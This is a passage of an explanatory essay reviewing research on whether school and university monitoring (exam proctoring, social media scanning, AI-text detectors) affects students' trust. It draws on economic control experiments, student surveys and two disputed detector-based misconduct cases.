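A school damages its reputation for integrity if it monitors students secretly or uses monitoring for something other than its stated purpose. Teachers told CDT in 2022 that their schools used monitoring more often for discipline than for safety, although many families had accepted it for safety reasons. Exam software can also collect more than students expect. *Examining the Examiners* (Balash, Kim and colleagues, 2021) found that the browser extension from Honorlock, a proctoring company, could become active on any web page whose address contained certain common terms, even when the student was not taking an exam. Fewer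 than half of the surveyed students who had installed a proctoring extension later removed or disabled it.

### Comfort, privacy concern and resignation

Surveys often measure something close to trust, such as comfort with monitoring, and report it as trust. A pupil may be comfortable because she believes nobody reads her messages, so she isn't relying on anyone's goodwill. Another may trust her teacher completely and still hate having a camera in her bedroom.

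Privacy concern is worry about who gets the information and what they do with it. The worry may be about the software company or hackers rather than the school. Resignation means putting up with monitoring because there is no way out of it. In a survey, a resigned student can look like a trusting one, since neither objects. If the school let them refuse without penalty, only the resigned student would do so.

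### Control as a sign of distrust

In "The Hidden Costs of Control" (2006), the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld studied how people react when someone shows distrust in them. They had students in Switzerland play a game in anonymous pairs. One player, the agent, had 120 points and could give any number of them to the other, the principal, who started with none. The principal received two points for each point the agent gave. Before the agent gave anything, the principal chose whether to impose a minimum, which was fixed at 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the session.

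A completely selfish agent would give nothing if the principal set no minimum and exactly the minimum if the principal set one, so a principal who expects selfishness should always set a minimum. The agents said what they would give in each case before they learned what the principal had chosen. These are the approximate results.

| Minimum available | Principals who set it | Average given when free | Average given under the minimum |
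|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 26% | 25 | 12 |
| 10 points | 29% | 23 | 18 |
| 20 points | 48% | 27 | 25 |

The lowest minimum reduced the average the most, by about half. A minimum can lower the average if it offends generous agents. Suppose one agent gives nothing when free and another gives 40, for an average of 20. A minimum of 10 forces the selfish agent up to 10, but if the generous agent takes offence and drops to 15, the average falls to 12.5. A higher minimum makes selfish agents give more and leaves generous ones less room to cut back, so it can roughly offset the effect of the offence it causes.

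Many of the agents who gave less said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. When Falk and Kosfeld imposed the same 10-point minimum themselves in other sessions, agents gave considerably more than when the principal had chosen it, so the principal's choice seems to have offended them more than the limit itself. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* similarly found that control did less harm when it followed impersonal rules. By this logic, a university policy that covers every exam should cause less offence than a lecturer's decision to switch on the cameras for one class.

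Later experiments have made the original result look less dramatic. Another team repeated the low and medium versions of the game four times, with 476 participants. The results largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but these were usually too small to cancel the benefit of the minimum. The same participants also answered Falk and Kosfeld's questionnaire about imaginary workplaces, and reacted to control there as badly as people had in the original study. The team then ran the game with 228 people who received a flat fee whatever they did, and the hidden costs outweighed the benefits again. People apparently punish distrust more readily when they lose no money by doing so. A student also loses nothing by saying in a survey that monitoring has ruined her motivation, so such answers may exaggerate what she would do in a course that counts.

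The relationship between the two people may also matter. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer found that control worked better online than in the laboratory, and that people playing online gave a smaller reward to principals who left them free. This suggests that people mind distrust less when it comes from a distant stranger. But Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025), in *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, cite an experiment in which even weak monitoring reduced effort when the two people had social ties, as a pupil has with a teacher she has known for two years.

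Dorner and Fellner-Röhling came closer to measuring trust than experiments that record only how much an agent gives. They ran an online experiment with 244 pairs of principals and agents, nearly all of them students. The agents spent five rounds dragging sliders to the midpoint of a line, for pay. In some rounds they earned nothing unless they placed a minimum number of sliders correctly. Either the principal or an algorithm acting for the principal decided whether the minimum applied, though setting a minimum isn't the same as monitoring. Afterwards, each agent received 100 points and could send any of them to the principal. The researchers tripled whatever the agent sent, and the principal could return as much as they liked. Sending points is a small act of trust in Mayer and colleagues' sense, because it leaves the agent vulnerable to the principal.

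Agents who had worked under a minimum were less likely to send anything. The amount sent, which averaged 56 points, didn't differ significantly. Trust didn't detectably differ between a minimum of 4 sliders, which nearly anyone could manage, and a minimum of 26, which was more than the average person had placed in a practice round. The main tests found no difference between principals who had chosen the minimum themselves and those whose algorithm had chosen it, although the paper's abstract attributes the loss of trust to human control.

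If that holds up, people may blame someone for a decision that person didn't make. Pupils could blame their teacher, for example, for monitoring software that the district bought. Control by a human principal also improved the agents' performance, while control by the algorithm had no effect on it. A school could therefore get more work out of its students while losing some of their trust.

### What students say about exam software

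In late 2020, Balash and colleagues surveyed 102 people who had taken online proctored exams. Most were American students in their late teens or early twenties. An instructor, university or testing body had required proctoring for 97 percent of them. Fifty-two percent thought it invaded their privacy too much, and 61 percent were concerned about sharing personal information with proctoring companies. Even so, 45 percent were comfortable with the monitoring overall, while 37 percent were uncomfortable.

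Some participants explained this apparent contradiction. One thought the software was "a safe place to share information" because the school required it. Another was no more worried about the company than about the school. Balash and colleagues suggest that students may be reluctant to object because they trust their institutions and because those institutions have power over them. These students trusted a company they knew little about because they trusted their university. If the company later leaked their identity documents, the university would probably share the blame.

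This evidence is about how trust affects students' views of monitoring, not whether monitoring reduces trust. Almost none of the students had been free to refuse monitoring, so those who accepted it may have been resigned to it rather than trusting. Only two participants said the software had accused them of cheating, so the survey provides little evidence about trust after an accusation.

The survey answers were much milder than the reviews of proctoring extensions in Google's online store. Balash and colleagues classed 83 percent of 613 such reviews as negative, but people who had an uneventful exam had little reason to write one.

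### Monitoring of social media

*Attitudes Toward School-Based Surveillance of Adolescents’ Social Media Activity* (2024) reports an October 2019 survey about schools that scan students' public posts for signs of danger. The participants were 206 people aged 18 to 22, 205 parents, 77 teachers and 41 school administrators. Support among the young adults averaged 3.84 on a seven-point scale, just below the midpoint, while the other three groups averaged between 4.76 and 4.92. The young adults also saw fewer benefits and greater risks than the other groups did.

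The article describes the young adults as the most polarised group, with most of them strongly for or strongly against. This description comes from their written comments, and their ratings don't support it very well. The ratings, on a seven-point scale, had a standard deviation of 1.81. It would have been 2 if equal numbers had chosen each point, and higher still if most had been split between the two extremes. Many of the young adults must therefore have answered near the middle.

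The article's finding about an "erosion of trust" also comes from the comments. One young adult predicted that the practice "would brew animosity towards the schools". Another liked the idea but had once got into trouble over someone else's post, and warned that "you can't trust teachers to be fair, they are only human". More accurate software wouldn't remove that distrust, because it came from how a teacher had treated the student.

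None of the questions measured trust, and the researchers surveyed young adults rather than pupils, though a few may still have been in high school. In an earlier study the article mentions, students at schools with indoor security cameras felt less safe and rated the school lower for support and equity, which resemble benevolence and integrity, two of the grounds of trust. Students at schools with outdoor cameras felt safer. Here too, schools may have had trouble before they installed the cameras.

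### Comfort from year to year

CDT has asked American parents and high school students every year whether they are comfortable with monitoring. Laird and colleagues report that between 49 and 68 percent of each group said they were comfortable from the 2021–22 to the 2024–25 school year.

Laird and colleagues conclude that comfort with monitoring lags behind its use, because nearly 90 percent of teachers say their school monitors students. But the percentages for comfort and use measure different things. If 89 percent of schools monitor students and 60 percent of all students are comfortable with it, comfort is 29 points lower than use, even though most students at monitored schools are comfortable with it.

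CDT surveyed 1,316 students in 2024 and 1,030 in 2025, so a difference of up to about four percentage points between those years could be due to chance. CDT also recruits new people for each survey. Of the high school students eligible for the 2021–22 survey, only those in grade 9 were still in school three years later. A fall in comfort could mean that students changed their minds, or that younger students had different views from the start.

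Laird and colleagues also found that half of the students agreed that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teacher. The share was 46 percent among students who reported few or no uses of AI in their classes and 56 percent among those who reported many. The statement covers AI in general, including lesson planning and tutoring programs, so the result isn't specific to monitoring, and feeling connected to a teacher isn't the same as trusting one. In response to a more direct question about trust, about one in ten teachers said that an AI system, which could have been of any kind, had damaged their school's trust with the community during the year.

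### Two disputes over AI detectors

Being accused damages a student's trust more than being watched by a camera, because she then depends on the institution to treat her fairly. In October 2025 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that the Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90 percent of them related to AI. The university said these figures were substantially overstated. Its staff had been using an AI-text detector from the plagiarism-checking company Turnitin. Some students had to hand over notes and their internet search histories to clear themselves.

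One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. While she was applying for graduate jobs, her transcript said that her results had been withheld. About a quarter of the referrals were dismissed, and the university stopped using the detector in March 2025. The dismissal rate isn't the detector's error rate, because an investigation may clear a guilty student for lack of evidence or punish an innocent one.

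Adelphi University in New York State found a first-year student responsible for using AI in a history essay after Turnitin's detector flagged it. The student denied using AI and sued. In early 2026 a state judge ruled that the university's decision had no valid basis and ordered it to clear his record. Courts in such cases generally examine whether an institution acted reasonably, so the ruling doesn't establish who wrote the essay.

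Both students cleared their names, but nobody measured whether they or their classmates trusted the universities less afterwards. If they did, the wrong flag was probably only part of the reason. A software mistake reflects on a university's ability, whereas making a student wait six months for an outcome, or disclose her searches, reflects on its benevolence and integrity. The American school student in NPR's report had a similar but smaller complaint, since her teacher lowered her grade without reading her message.

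### When nobody checks

Honest students also rely on a school to protect the value of their work. Suppose a university gives an A to the top 20 students in a class of 100. If cheating lifts 10 students into the top 20, 10 honest students miss out on an A. They could reasonably conclude that the university lacks integrity if it knew about the cheating and did nothing, or lacks ability if it never noticed.

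Many students see proctoring as a protection. In Balash and colleagues' survey, 42 percent mentioned preventing cheating when asked about its benefits, and half agreed it was a good way to monitor remote exams. Sixty-three percent said it made them less likely to cheat, though 60 percent thought they could still cheat. Most of the programming students whose keystrokes Provena recorded thought it made grading fairer.

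Monitoring for safety also has supporters. In the *Student Activity Monitoring Software Polling Research Slides*, most teachers, parents and students said its benefits outweighed its risks, and parents were broadly comfortable with everything the software could do. Some young adults in the social media survey wanted schools to look for bullying because victims rarely tell anyone. A school that learns from an alert that a child is suicidal and does nothing would lose far more trust than one that calls the parents.

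These are good reasons to expect that trust can suffer when schools don't monitor, but nobody seems to have tested this by comparing honest students' trust in courses with and without proctoring. Schools may also face a conflict between parents and pupils. The same software could reassure a mother who worries about bullying but make her son feel that his teachers suspect him.

### What might preserve trust

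Schools could tell students about monitoring in advance, explain its purpose, have a person review each flag, allow appeals and give students a say in the rules. Balash and colleagues recommend several such measures, including getting students' consent, explaining clearly why the software was chosen and helping students remove it after the exam. The study didn't test whether any of these measures improves trust.

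In a 2002 article, Audrey Hovorka-Mead and colleagues reported that seasonal student employees considered electronic monitoring fairer when they had known about it beforehand. Telling students about monitoring also prevents the loss of trust that comes from discovering it in secret use, though very intrusive monitoring may still put them off even if they know about it.

Telling people why they are being monitored can help if they believe the reason. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling cite an experiment in which the hidden costs of control disappeared when people saw the control as legitimate. Presenting monitoring as feedback can also help if feedback is its real purpose.

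There is better evidence that giving people a say helps. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set students a goal for a work task. Some students could give their opinion before the goal was set, some only after it was final, and others not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure was fairest, but even those who spoke too late to change the goal thought it was fairer than those who never spoke did. This is encouraging for schools that consult students, but it also means that a school could make a bad policy seem fair by consulting students after the decision is final.

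Other researchers have run games like Falk and Kosfeld's in which both players agreed on the minimum or were both bound by it. A minimum they had agreed on often did not reduce effort, and players did not hold back effort in response to a minimum that bound them both. A university could likewise bind itself along with its students, for example by promising to drop any accusation it does not settle within two weeks. No study appears to have tested this.

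No one seems to have tested whether human review or a right of appeal preserves students' trust in monitoring. Review can correct some mistakes, as the dismissals in Australia show, but it may not reassure a student who distrusts the reviewer, such as the young adult who thought teachers couldn't be fair.

What an institution says after a mistake may also affect students' trust. In experiments published in 2004, Peter Kim and colleagues had people watch a job applicant respond to an accusation about past work. An apology restored trust better than a denial when the accusation was about incompetence, but a denial worked better when it was about dishonesty. A university that admits its detector was wrong may therefore regain trust quite well, unless students suspect that it knew the detector was unreliable and used it anyway.

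David Yeager and colleagues tested a way to restore trust in schools that didn't involve monitoring. They gave some American seventh-graders a note with the comments on an essay, saying that the teacher had high standards and believed they could meet them. In a 2017 article, the researchers reported that Black pupils who had received the note got into less trouble the following year and were later more likely to go to college. The samples were small, and it would be remarkable if one note had such lasting effects. But the note expressed confidence in the pupil, which is roughly the opposite of the message that agents in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment took from being set a minimum.

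### Trust before and after monitoring

No published study seems to have measured the same students' trust before and after their school began monitoring them. Balash and colleagues surveyed people once, as did the social media researchers, and CDT draws a new sample each year. It is therefore hard to tell whether monitoring makes students distrustful or whether distrustful students object more to monitoring.

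Even a study that followed the same pupils could mislead if all of them were monitored. The 2017 article also reports on 277 Black and white American pupils who answered surveys twice a year from sixth to eighth grade. Black pupils' trust in their school fell as they became more aware of racial bias in its discipline, and by seventh grade there was a large gap in trust between the two groups. If a school had installed monitoring software during those years, researchers who only compared trust before and after would have attributed the whole decline to the software. They would need to include similar schools without the software, and to ask about ability, benevolence and integrity separately, since pupils' trust in a school might rise on one of these and fall on another.
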